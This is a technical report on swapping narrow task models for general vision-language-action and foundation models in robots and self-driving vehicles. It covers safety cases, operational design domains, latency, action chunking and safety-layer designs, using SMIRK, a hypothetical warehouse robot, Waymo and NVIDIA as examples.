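# Replacing narrow task models with general foundation models in robots, vehicles and drones

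## Narrow task models, general models and the terms of safety engineering

Most robots, self-driving vehicles and drones run on several separate programs. One finds people in the camera image, another works out a route, and others turn the wheels or move an arm. Many of these programs are narrow task models, which are machine-learning models trained for one job with a fixed set of outputs. Since about 2023, robot builders have begun to replace them with foundation models, large models trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. The version built for robots is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements.

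Replacing a narrow model with a general one creates a problem in machines that can injure people, even when the general model is better on average. Safety engineers know how to check a narrow model because it has a short list of possible outputs, and they can test each one. A general model has no such list, so engineers need another way to judge whether the machine is safe enough, and it is not obvious what that should be.

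### A person detector and its short list

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for cars that reacts to pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers insist that it should never be used in a real vehicle. But they published all of it, including the safety argument, so readers can see what checking a narrow model involves.

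SMIRK is built around a YOLOv5 model, a common type of object detector. The model takes one camera image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. SMIRK's detector has only one class, pedestrian, while others of this type have more, such as person, bicycle and truck. Whoever trains the detector chooses the list of classes, and the detector cannot output any class outside it.

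With one class there are two ways to go wrong. The detector can miss a pedestrian, or it can mark one where there is none, and then the car brakes for a ghost. The developers turned these two hazards into numbers, which apply once the radar puts an object less than four seconds from collision:

- The detector identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
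- False detections within 80 metres stay below 0.1% per image.
- In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian in at most one image.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

Testing all this was tedious but finite. It used 4,928 simulated scenarios, made by sending eight human figures through 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting position. Another 100 scenarios had cones, spheres and other shapes that the brake should ignore. Three of the eight figures appeared only in the final verification data, so a model that had just memorised its training figures would fail.

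SMIRK is a small modular stack, a system of separate components that pass defined data to one another. The radar reports an object, a short program computes the time to collision, the detector examines the latest image, two further checks follow, and a brake manager sends the braking signal. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe larger stacks with a similar structure. Sensors collect data, perception components turn the data into objects, planning components predict what may happen and choose a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. Engineers derive safety requirements for each learned component by working out how it could contribute to an accident. When something goes wrong, they can inspect the data passed between components to find the one that failed.

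Safety engineering is still not easy for narrow models. The short list covers only outputs, and the inputs to a camera on a public road are as unpredictable for a pedestrian detector as for any other system. Borg and colleagues produced a large safety argument even for one empty country road in good weather.

### What a foundation model opens up

*Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's foundation model research centre (CRFM), defines these models as trained on broad data and adaptable to many later tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that introduced the term, says the name is meant to stress that the models are central "yet incomplete". The incompleteness matters for safety because somebody still has to build the general model into a particular machine, and it is the machine that can hurt people.

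Google's 2023 work on robots illustrates the change. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) recounts that PaLM-E first wrote English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", which a second, smaller model turned into movement. The next team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to output movements directly, producing RT-2, the first model to be called a VLA. In one trial, researchers put a Coke can on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although the robot training data contained nothing about her. The model had learned about her earlier, from internet text and images.

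A list of the robot's trained tasks would not have included this one. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a stranger, more recent case, in which an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five iterations, it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The output format is still rigid. RT-2 outputs a short row of numbers that set the gripper's position, angle and opening, and a program can check them as easily as a detector's boxes. A detector's correct answer depends only on the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is standing there. The correct output for a VLA also depends on the instruction, so the same numbers in the same scene can be right under one instruction and dangerous under another.

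In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects a car. If a passenger tells the vehicle to reverse, it may comply without adequately checking what is behind it. They argue that earlier methods for assuring learned driving components do not cover such hazards, and that developers must now also show that the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. They break both requirements down by driving situation, listing nine for their example system, including standing at an intersection, overtaking and reversing.

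The nine situations could serve as the missing list, in place of a list of outputs. They help only partly, because there is no limit to the sentences a passenger might say in each. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the wider shift for machines in open environments, from giving guarantees about known operating parameters to anticipating novel inputs. Another option is a list of outcomes that must never happen, such as driving into a person. That list stays short however capable the model becomes, but it is much harder to show that a model avoids those outcomes than to write them down.

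### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Safety engineers already have words for most of what follows, and SMIRK supplies an example of nearly all of them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from driving, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, mentions weather, geography, time of day and traffic among the conditions. SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane asphalt road in open country, in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves at a steady speed in a straight line. BSI (2023) has a separate entry for the conditions in which a system is actually deployed, and notes that some of them may lie outside the ODD.

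Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same, so a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian in the dark. A shift can happen without the system leaving its ODD. In another of their examples, a Chinese road sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may still fail on that sign because it appeared in so few training images. Foundation models make it less clear what counts as a shift. Taylor Swift was absent from RT-2's robot data but present in its web data, so whether her photograph counted as a shift depends on which training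 data it is compared with.

NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product meets each written requirement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation shows that the product does what its users need in the place where they need it, which means the requirements themselves have to be right. Measuring whether SMIRK misses more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres is verification. But the requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK could pass every test and still fail to stop for someone who has collapsed on the road. Validation ought to catch this. A general model has many more uses for which someone has to check that the requirements fit, so validation may be the bigger job of the two.

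A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's safety case covers the learned component and draws on 34 items, including data specifications, training logs and test results, each supporting a claim about the pedestrian detector or its data. Regulators increasingly expect this kind of argument. The first global rules for driverless systems, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

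A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a safer action. SMIRK has an anomaly detector that compares each suspicious image with the training data, and a set of rules that rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If an image fails either check, the car does not brake. The developers judged that a driver could brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but could not counteract sudden braking for one who wasn't there. In a vehicle without a driver, the same alarm should probably stop the vehicle.

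A fallback controller is a simple, well-checked controller that takes over when a monitor flags the main one as unsafe. SMIRK has none because the driver fills that role, but self-driving vehicles need one. China's mandatory standard of July 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers self-driving cars that may prompt a person to take over. If the person does not respond, the car must carry out a "minimum risk" manoeuvre. A simple routine that only slows the car and stops it in a safe place would be a fallback controller.

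### A warehouse robot at 2 metres per second

A hypothetical wheeled robot with one arm carries plastic boxes between shelves and packing benches. It moves at 2 metres per second, faster than most people walk, and people work in the same aisles. Its operational design domain (ODD) is one building with a dry, level floor, working lights and people on foot.

Today the robot runs on a modular stack. A person detector marks people, forklifts, pallets and other robots in the camera image. A route planner uses a stored map to find a path that avoids forbidden areas. The arm has a few fixed skills, such as lifting a box off a shelf and setting it on a bench. The operator can test how often the detector misses a person, whether the planner ever routes the robot through a forbidden area, and how often each skill drops a box.

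The proposal would replace the detector, the planner and the arm skills with one vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes spoken tasks. A worker would say "bring the two blue boxes from aisle six to the end bench, and go round the wet patch", and the model would output the wheel and arm movements. The motor controllers and the emergency stop button would stay.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* that the Polish company Nomagic already has a vision-language-action model (VLA) working in paying customers' warehouses. By the company's count, robots there now cause about half as many calls for human help. Fewer stalled robots are a good commercial reason to want a VLA, but the figure doesn't show whether people near the robots are safer.

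Latency and common-cause failure matter for any calculation about this example. Latency is the time between sensing something and acting on it. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 20 centimetres before it starts braking if latency is a tenth of a second, and a metre if it is half a second. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several functions because they share a part. In today's system, if an update degrades the person detector, the planner still keeps the robot out of forbidden areas. With a single VLA, one bad round of training could damage person detection, route choice and arm control together, and engineers would have no intermediate box labelled "person" to inspect.

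### What "replacement" can mean

People use the word for changes that differ a great deal in what they do to the safety argument.

The mildest change adds a general model above the narrow ones. In the warehouse, a language model would turn the spoken task into a sequence of existing commands: go to aisle six, lift a box, go to the end bench, set it down. PaLM-E worked roughly like this. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh et al., 2025) defines a VLA as a model that generates the control commands itself, which excludes models that only pick from a set of trained skills. The distinction is useful for safety because a model that only picks leaves the short list of skills and its tests in place, and the new errors concern which skill runs and when.

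An operator can also swap a single component. For example, a general vision model could replace the person detector and pass the planner the same kind of bounding boxes as before. The operator could then run the old detector tests on the new model, but those tests would not cover anything else it can do.

Replacing the whole stack is what the warehouse proposal asks for, and it is the change that removes the list.

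Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tried all three arrangements on one two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. In each of the 20 scenes in the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. A conventional pipeline that used the general image model SAM 3 to find objects succeeded in 30% of the scenes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% when it controlled the movements directly. When Astra instead chose from predefined movements, its success rate was only 25% on the easier test, which had one object and one container.

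Twenty scenes is a very small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap between 30% and 90%. The reason for the poor result with predefined movements is less clear, because the model chose them from text descriptions, which may have handicapped it. Still, the arrangement that would be easiest to check did worst, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to gain the new abilities while keeping the old tests. The replacement was also incomplete, because Toropov kept the robot's own low-level controller throughout, as the motor controllers would be kept in the warehouse.

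The warehouse operator may not need the full replacement to get the advertised benefits. Spoken tasks require only a language model on top of the existing system. To justify replacing the person detector and the planner as well, the operator should be able to name something they do badly now.

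## How a general model turns images and instructions into movement, and how fast

To judge the new model as a replacement for the detector, the planner and the arm skills, the warehouse operator needs to know how it turns a camera image into wheel movement. The operator also needs to know how long this takes, because the robot keeps rolling while the model computes.

### One step from image to movement

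OpenVLA, an openly released VLA from 2024, takes one colour image and one instruction at each step, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes. Two image encoders turn the image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch, and a projection module converts these into the format of tokens, the word fragments that a language model normally processes. The language backbone, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then processes the patches and words together, connecting the words "blue box" to the patches that show one. An action decoder turns the result into seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. An ordinary controller converts those numbers into motor commands.

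OpenVLA takes one image, with no earlier frames, so almost nothing in its input distinguishes a parked forklift from a moving one. Newer models take in more. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that accepts up to four camera views, each with up to six past frames, and the positions of the robot's joints.

In mathematical terms, the policy is a conditional probability distribution:

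p_θ(A | o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the instruction, and A is the movement. θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given an image and an instruction, the model assigns higher probability to some movements than to others, and the robot carries out one of them.

Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recordings of a robot doing the task, usually with a person operating it. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

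L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(A | o, ℓ)]

where E is the average over all the recorded moments. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the movement in the recording.

This formula doesn't measure harm. A one-centimetre error counts about the same whether the robot sets a box down off target or passes too close to a worker's hand. People recording demonstrations presumably also avoid steering a robot at someone to show how it should recover, so the average includes few such moments.

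### Tokens, regression and flow matching

The oldest kind of VLA treats movement as text. For each of the seven numbers, *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Each bin's token replaces one of the language model's 256 least-used tokens.

Suppose that range for the gripper's sideways movement is −5 to +5 centimetres per step. Each bin is then 10/256 of a centimetre wide, about 0.39 millimetres. To encode a movement of +1.2 centimetres, the encoder adds 5 to get 6.2, divides by the bin width to get 158.7, and drops the fraction to get token 158. When the model outputs token 158, the decoder returns the middle of that bin, 1.19 centimetres, so the rounding error is about a tenth of a millimetre.

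The encoding also limits the sideways movement the model can command in one step to 4.98 centimetres, the distance represented by the highest token, 255. This may help with safety, because the limit holds even when the model is wrong.

The language model is slow because it produces these tokens one at a time. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) reports seven tokens per step, so planning ten steps ahead takes 70 passes through a model with billions of parameters. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes FAST+, a compression method that reduces the number of tokens. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, and then merges frequent combinations into single tokens.

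A model can also skip the tokens and output the numbers directly. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, does this with what *Physical AI* (2026) calls an L1 regression head. Training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded movements, and the model produces all the numbers in a single pass.

Regression gives one answer even where the demonstrations contain several. Suppose the vehicle passes a pallet on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. Every path between those two has the same average absolute error, including the one straight into the pallet. With squared error, which is also common, the path into the pallet has the lowest average error.

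Flow matching, and the closely related method of diffusion, largely avoid this problem. The model starts from random noise and turns it into a movement in a few steps, as *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) explains. In training, the program mixes a recorded movement A with random noise ε in varying proportions, x = (1 − s)ε + sA, with s between 0 and 1. A network v_θ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

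L(θ) = E‖v_θ(x, s, o, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖²

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement, so the model starts with pure noise and shifts it in the direction the network predicts. If the noise for the sideways movement is −0.8 centimetres and the network predicts a velocity of 2.0, five steps of 0.4 centimetres bring it to +1.2 centimetres. Different noise might produce a path round the other side of the pallet, but it should seldom produce one through it.

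Randomness in a model's output makes testing harder. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, ran several models repeatedly on the same images. The outputs of SmolVLA, a small flow-matching model, differed by as much as 1.96, where a difference of 2.0 means the gripper command flipped between open and closed. This is probably because the model starts from random noise. pi0-FAST, which outputs tokens, gave the same actions every time.

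A token model assigns a probability to every bin, so a runtime monitor could raise an alarm when the chosen bin's probability is low. A flow-matching model doesn't directly produce this probability because, as Ai and colleagues note, its training only approximates the likelihood in the formula above.

### What the robot cannot react to during an action chunk

Most VLAs now produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one call. π0.7 outputs 50 movements at a time. Most of its robots carry out 50 movements a second, and they switch to the next chunk after the first 15 or 25 movements, which take 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

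During that time the robot follows a plan based on an older image. If a worker steps out from between two shelves just after the camera took it, the rest of the chunk stays the same. It also stays the same if the box slips out of the gripper, or if someone tells the model to stop. (The emergency stop button still works, because it bypasses the model.)

A developer can shorten the chunk, but then the model has to run more often, and many models are too slow for that. Frequent changes of plan can also make the robot jerk where one chunk meets the next. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that two successive chunks can both be reasonable and still not fit together, for example if one goes left round the pallet and the next goes right.

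### From SayCan to π0.7

In 2022 the language model still only chose among ready-made skills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a Google system for a mobile robot in a kitchen. It scored every available skill by multiplying two probabilities:

score = p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill succeeds, given the current scene)

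SayCan scored each skill by multiplying two factors. The language model supplied the first, and a separate network trained on the robot's own attempts supplied the second, so "pick up the apple" scored low when there was no apple in view. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, added it to the language model's text and repeated the calculation until "done" scored highest. Across 101 tasks, the second factor nearly doubled performance. SayCan's list of 551 skills is long, but a tester can still work through it.

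RT-2 removed the list a year later. It was trained on a mix of web images and text and demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023, *RT-2*). The web data let it recognise Taylor Swift, but it learned no arm movements beyond those in the robot data.

The largest RT-2 model had 55 billion parameters, far too many to run on the robot, so it ran in a cloud service that the robot reached over the network. It produced one to three commands a second, while a version with 5 billion parameters produced about five. One cloud service could control several robots, which is economical, but any fault in the service or the network would then affect all of them at once.

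Physical Intelligence's models are smaller than earlier ones. *π0* (2024) combined a language backbone with an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the chunk of actions by flow matching. π0.7 keeps this design and has about 5 billion parameters, 860 million of them in the action expert.

π0.7 also learned from failures. Ai and colleagues included poor demonstrations and botched attempts by earlier models, each labelled with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether it contained a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. This let one general model match several versions that the company had tuned for single tasks, such as making espresso. It also means that the model has learned to reproduce bad behaviour when the prompt describes it, so anyone putting it into a safety-critical machine should fix those lines of the prompt and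 protect them from change.

Many recent designs pair a slow component for reasoning with a fast one for controlling movement. In π0.7, a second copy of the architecture can write the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and an image generator can draw what the scene should look like a moment later. The generator starts a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds. In the meantime, the action expert, which controls movement, keeps using the latest finished picture.

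*RAVEL* (2026) splits slow and fast processing within a single VLA. The action part reuses each output of the slow backbone for several updates and gets new camera input through a lightweight image encoder. Only that encoder can detect a person who walks into the aisle between two backbone updates, and a high success rate at moving boxes would not show that it does.

### World action models

NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* distinguishes world action models from VLAs by their pretraining. A VLA begins as a vision-language model, while a world action model begins as a video model or another model that predicts how a scene will change. Starting from video is attractive because robot demonstrations are scarce and expensive and, as Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) argues, video is practically unlimited.

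In 2026, these models took the lead among open models on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that succeeded in 42.9% of attempts, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. Praxis-1, with 27 billion parameters, then reached 46.2%, according to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026).

Speed comparisons for world action models depend on whether they measure computing time per second of robot motion or per call. On a data-centre processor, the fastest version of FLUX 3 Action needs 0.015 seconds of computing for each second of motion, less than half of π0.5's 0.032. But it predicts 2.13 seconds of motion per call and π0.5 predicts one second, so a single call takes about 0.03 seconds with either model. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX 3 Action, warns that the model's advantage is not in latency per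 call. A robot moving at warehouse speed would travel over four metres if it carried out the whole 2.13-second prediction before taking a new image.

The same company says that latency and size limit frontier reasoning systems in practice. These limits apply to models such as GPT-6 Astra when they control a robot directly.

### Where the time goes

A robot that must react quickly, or keep working when the network fails, needs the model on board. Xu and colleagues measured what that costs. They ran 18 open models, one of them with two different action decoders, on two embedded computers, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor and an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. Every model got the same two camera images and the same instruction. The researchers divided each call into seven stages, which look like this for three of the models on the Jetson:

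| Stage (milliseconds) | GR00T N1.7, flow matching, 3.1 billion parameters | OpenVLA-OFT, one parallel pass, 7.7 billion | VLA-0, one token at a time, 3.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing images and text on the main processor | 14 | 49 | 11 |
| Copying the data to the graphics processor | 1 | 1 | included in another stage |
| Encoding the images | 20 | 44 | 48 |
| First pass of the language model | 19 | 155 | included in another stage |
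| Generating the actions | 68 | 2 | 6,236 |
| Converting the output to robot units | under 1 | 3 | under 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | under 1 | 2 |
| Total | 123 | 254 | 6,297 |

Generating the actions was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations. The time this stage takes is roughly the number of repetitions multiplied by the time for each one. VLA-0 writes out its movements as 208 tokens, and GR00T N1.7, which is nearly the same size, was 53 times faster than VLA-0.

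Across all the models, a call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds on the Jetson, and between 114 milliseconds and 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer. Parameter count explained only 9% of the variance in latency on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD (both on a logarithmic scale). *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) also found that smaller models can be slower. Size still affects latency among models that produce actions the same way. OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter both work in one pass, but OpenVLA-OFT has about five times as many parameters and takes 2.7 times as long.

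Models that write out their reasoning before acting were slow. DeepThinkVLA took 2.4 seconds per call on the Jetson, but 0.14 seconds when the researchers made it skip the reasoning. They caution that the faster version needs its own test of task success.

About half the configurations could keep up with a simulated robot that carries out 20 movements a second. The test divides the time for a call by the number of movements in the chunk, so passing it does not show that a robot can react quickly enough to be safe. π0.5 passes easily because it produces 50 movements in 405 milliseconds, about 8 milliseconds each, but even its newest movement depends on an image at least 405 milliseconds old. Xu and colleagues suggest longer chunks for future models, which would help a robot fold laundry smoothly. Near people, longer chunks help only if the robot can drop the rest of a chunk when something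 changes.

Engineers also can't base a safety calculation on median latency alone, because they have to plan for the slowest call. One token-based model's latency varied by 122% over 24 images from a single task because some scenes needed more tokens than others, and 24 images are too few to find the slowest call.

### Faster software can change the movements

Optimised software can make these models much faster. Xu and colleagues cut a π0.5 call on the Jetson from 318 to 44 milliseconds, on a somewhat lighter workload, by compiling the model, replacing the software that runs it and storing many of its parameters in 4 bits. They cut a GR00T N1.7 call from 119 to 46 milliseconds in the same way. No such software existed yet for the other 16 models.

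The faster versions do not always give the same movements. When researchers compiled π0.5 and started it twice, the two copies gave opposite gripper commands on one of 11 test images, so one would have held on to the box and the other would have let go. A test of the original model is therefore poor evidence of how the optimised one will behave, and even restarting the robot's software may change what the robot does.

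### Memory

A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each needs

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes

for its parameters alone. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, it needs 3.5 gigabytes. The Jetson has 128 gigabytes, so either version fits, and so would Praxis-1 at 54 gigabytes. Small drones are a harder case, because they can carry neither as much hardware nor the battery for a computer that draws 40 to 130 watts.

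On a computer of this class, memory speed is often a tighter limit than memory size. The Jetson reads 273 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 51 milliseconds to read 14 gigabytes of parameters. A model that writes one token at a time must read nearly all its parameters for each token, so a ten-step movement with 70 tokens would take at least 3.6 seconds at 16 bits and 0.9 seconds at 4 bits. The action expert in π0.7 has only 860 million parameters, or 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits, which take about 6 milliseconds to read. π0.7 reads them five times per chunk, after one pass through the larger backbone.

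The same reasoning gives a quick estimate for any model:

minimum latency = sum over the parts of the model of max(operations ÷ computing speed, bytes ÷ memory speed)

*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) applies this formula to a model that steers a rover. The formula gives a minimum latency of 340 milliseconds on the Jetson. On a desktop graphics card, it gave 108 milliseconds but the measured latency was 225, so the actual latency on the Jetson would probably be well above 340 too.

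If a model runs too slowly on the robot's onboard computer, the operator can run it on a more powerful computer nearby. NVIDIA runs the larger version of its world action model, Cosmos 3, on a workstation that exchanges images and action chunks with the robot over the network. It also offers a version with 4 billion parameters for the Jetson. The workstation setup depends on a network, as RT-2 did.

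### Distance travelled during one decision

The table compares the warehouse robot's 2 metres per second with 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a normal speed for a car in town.

| Model | Time for one decision | Distance at 2 m/s | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on the Jetson, optimised | 44 ms | 0.09 m | 0.67 m |
| X-VLA on the Jetson, the fastest without optimisation | 77 ms | 0.15 m | 1.2 m |
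| π0.5 on the Jetson, not optimised | 405 ms | 0.81 m | 6.1 m |
| RT-2 in the cloud, at one command a second | 1,000 ms | 2.0 m | 15 m |
| VLA-0 on the Jetson | 6,293 ms | 12.6 m | 94 m |

These distances exclude braking, and they are optimistic because they assume that the person appears just before the camera takes an image. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) works out the worst case, in which the person appears just after. Under synchronous inference, the model and the robot take turns. The model has to finish its current computation, the robot has to carry out the whole chunk, and the model has to compute again before the movement can change. With latency L and a chunk that lasts D, the delay is D + 2L.

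Under asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, and the worst-case delay falls to 2L. For π0.5 on a data-centre processor with half-second chunks, this cut the delay from 546 to 46 milliseconds. With the optimised Jetson figure, the warehouse robot would travel about 1.2 metres before reacting if computation and movement alternated, and about 18 centimetres if they overlapped.

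Because overlapping keeps the robot moving while the model computes a new chunk, the robot has left the position the chunk was planned for by the time it is ready. Real-time chunking, from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), estimates the delay from recent ones and fits the new chunk to the movements the robot will make in the meantime. π0.7 uses a variant and was trained with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Longer delays are outside its training, so its stated conditions of use should include a maximum latency, as they would a maximum speed.

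VLASH uses a simpler method, adding the movements already under way to the robot's current position to predict where the next chunk will begin, then giving the model that position. During training, the researchers paired each image with several later positions so that the model learned to use the position it received. In a table-tennis test with a person serving, the robot returned 11 of 20 balls with VLASH and none with any of the three other methods. The model ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics card, so results might be worse on an embedded computer.

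The calculation corrects only the robot's own position, so it misses anything that has changed around the robot since the camera took the image. *EagleVLA* (2026) notes that this matters more as latency grows, and proposes training a module to predict the surroundings as well. This may work for a ball or a forklift whose path is already visible in the image, but it cannot work for a worker who was still hidden behind a shelf.

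## Deciding which parts of the system to hand to a general model

A builder can use a general model without putting it in the machine, or can make it the only program between the cameras and the motors. Several designs lie between these extremes, each giving the model more of the work than the last. Self-driving cars are best for comparing them because some of these designs are already on public roads.

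### A general model that stays in the data centre

The smallest step is to use the general model only during development and leave the onboard software unchanged. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving VLA with 34 billion parameters, for labelling recorded driving clips and critiquing how smaller models drive. The company says this shortens labelling from months to days. General models can also produce tests. The driverless-taxi company Waymo adapted a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and uses it to simulate events its cars would almost never record, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant (Waymo, 2026).

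Engineers can still inspect every signal in the vehicle and run every test they ran before. The gain in rare situations is indirect, because the narrow models get better training data and harder tests but still can't output anything outside their lists.

If a general model labels both the training data and the test data for a detector, the same mistake can get into both. For example, if it labels people in wheelchairs as carts, the detector will learn to do the same and will still pass the test. People should therefore label at least part of the test data.

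Waymo's development process could have a similar weakness. It uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software, the Critic and the simulator all derive from one foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could carry over to all three. Waymo also uses human experts and real-road data, which should catch some of what the Critic misses.

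### A planner that chooses among fixed skills

In the next design, the general model decides what to do and older software carries it out, as with SayCan in the kitchen. In a car, the model chooses a manoeuvre, such as yielding, changing lanes or stopping. Alpamayo 2 Super can output this choice, and a conventional planner can then work out the path.

Engineers can log every choice the model makes and test the detector, the map and each manoeuvre separately, but the choices themselves are harder to test. In NVIDIA's internal tests, the model's manoeuvres overlapped with the reference manoeuvres by about 75% for sideways movement but only 62% for speeding up and slowing down. A wrong choice won't necessarily cause a crash, because the planner still keeps the car away from other cars, but a needless stop on a motorway is dangerous even if the car carries it out well.

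Waymo illustrates the benefit of a general model with a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A conventional planner might drive past because nothing blocks the way. Waymo's cars carry a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo uses this model only for "hints", because such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging where things are. If a hint arrives late, the car still has its ordinary driving software.

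A general model may be worth consulting even when a specialised model drives the vehicle. On NVIDIA's test of reasoning about unfamiliar road scenes, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, compared with 0.433 for the specialised Alpamayo 2 Super.

### A general perception model with a conventional planner

Engineers can instead replace only the detectors with a general vision model, which gives the planner a list of objects and their positions. They can still run the old detector tests, and they can test the planner alone by giving it made-up lists.

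The general model can report things that no narrow detector has a class for, such as a mattress on the road. That helps only if the object list can include a mattress and the planner has a sensible rule for responding to it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends something close to this, with foundation models helping to build an explicit description of the scene but not controlling the machine directly. Safety requirements are about objects, distances and rules, so engineers need a description in those terms to check whether the requirements are met. It should include units, the time for which each entry is valid, an estimate of uncertainty and a way to report "unknown". The last seems especially important with a general model, which can usually produce a plausible name for anything in an image.

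In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. Any list of objects therefore leaves out something useful.

### An end-to-end model under a safety layer

An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a planned path or steering commands. A separate safety layer can check this output before the car acts. Waymo and NVIDIA both use this arrangement, but their safety layers are very different.

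Waymo's driving model has three parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, and another is the vision-language model that gives the hints. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains the parts together, using errors in the final path to adjust all three. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, and that the system can still have modules.

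The decoder receives readable data, such as objects and road layout, along with embeddings, which are learned vectors that people can't read. Engineers can test whether the first part of the system listed every pedestrian. But a complete list doesn't prove that the decoder took each one into account, because the decoder also uses the embeddings.

Waymo's validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it is AI-based rather than a conventional stack, and it may share information with the model it checks. In Waymo's 2025 description, the decoder that proposes the path also produces signals for validating it. If the driving model misses a cyclist, the validation layer could miss the same cyclist. Waymo doesn't explain in either document whether the layer also detects objects itself.

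NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end model for most driving and runs a classical safety stack in parallel. According to Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low. This can fail if the learned model is wrong and the evaluator's confidence stays high.

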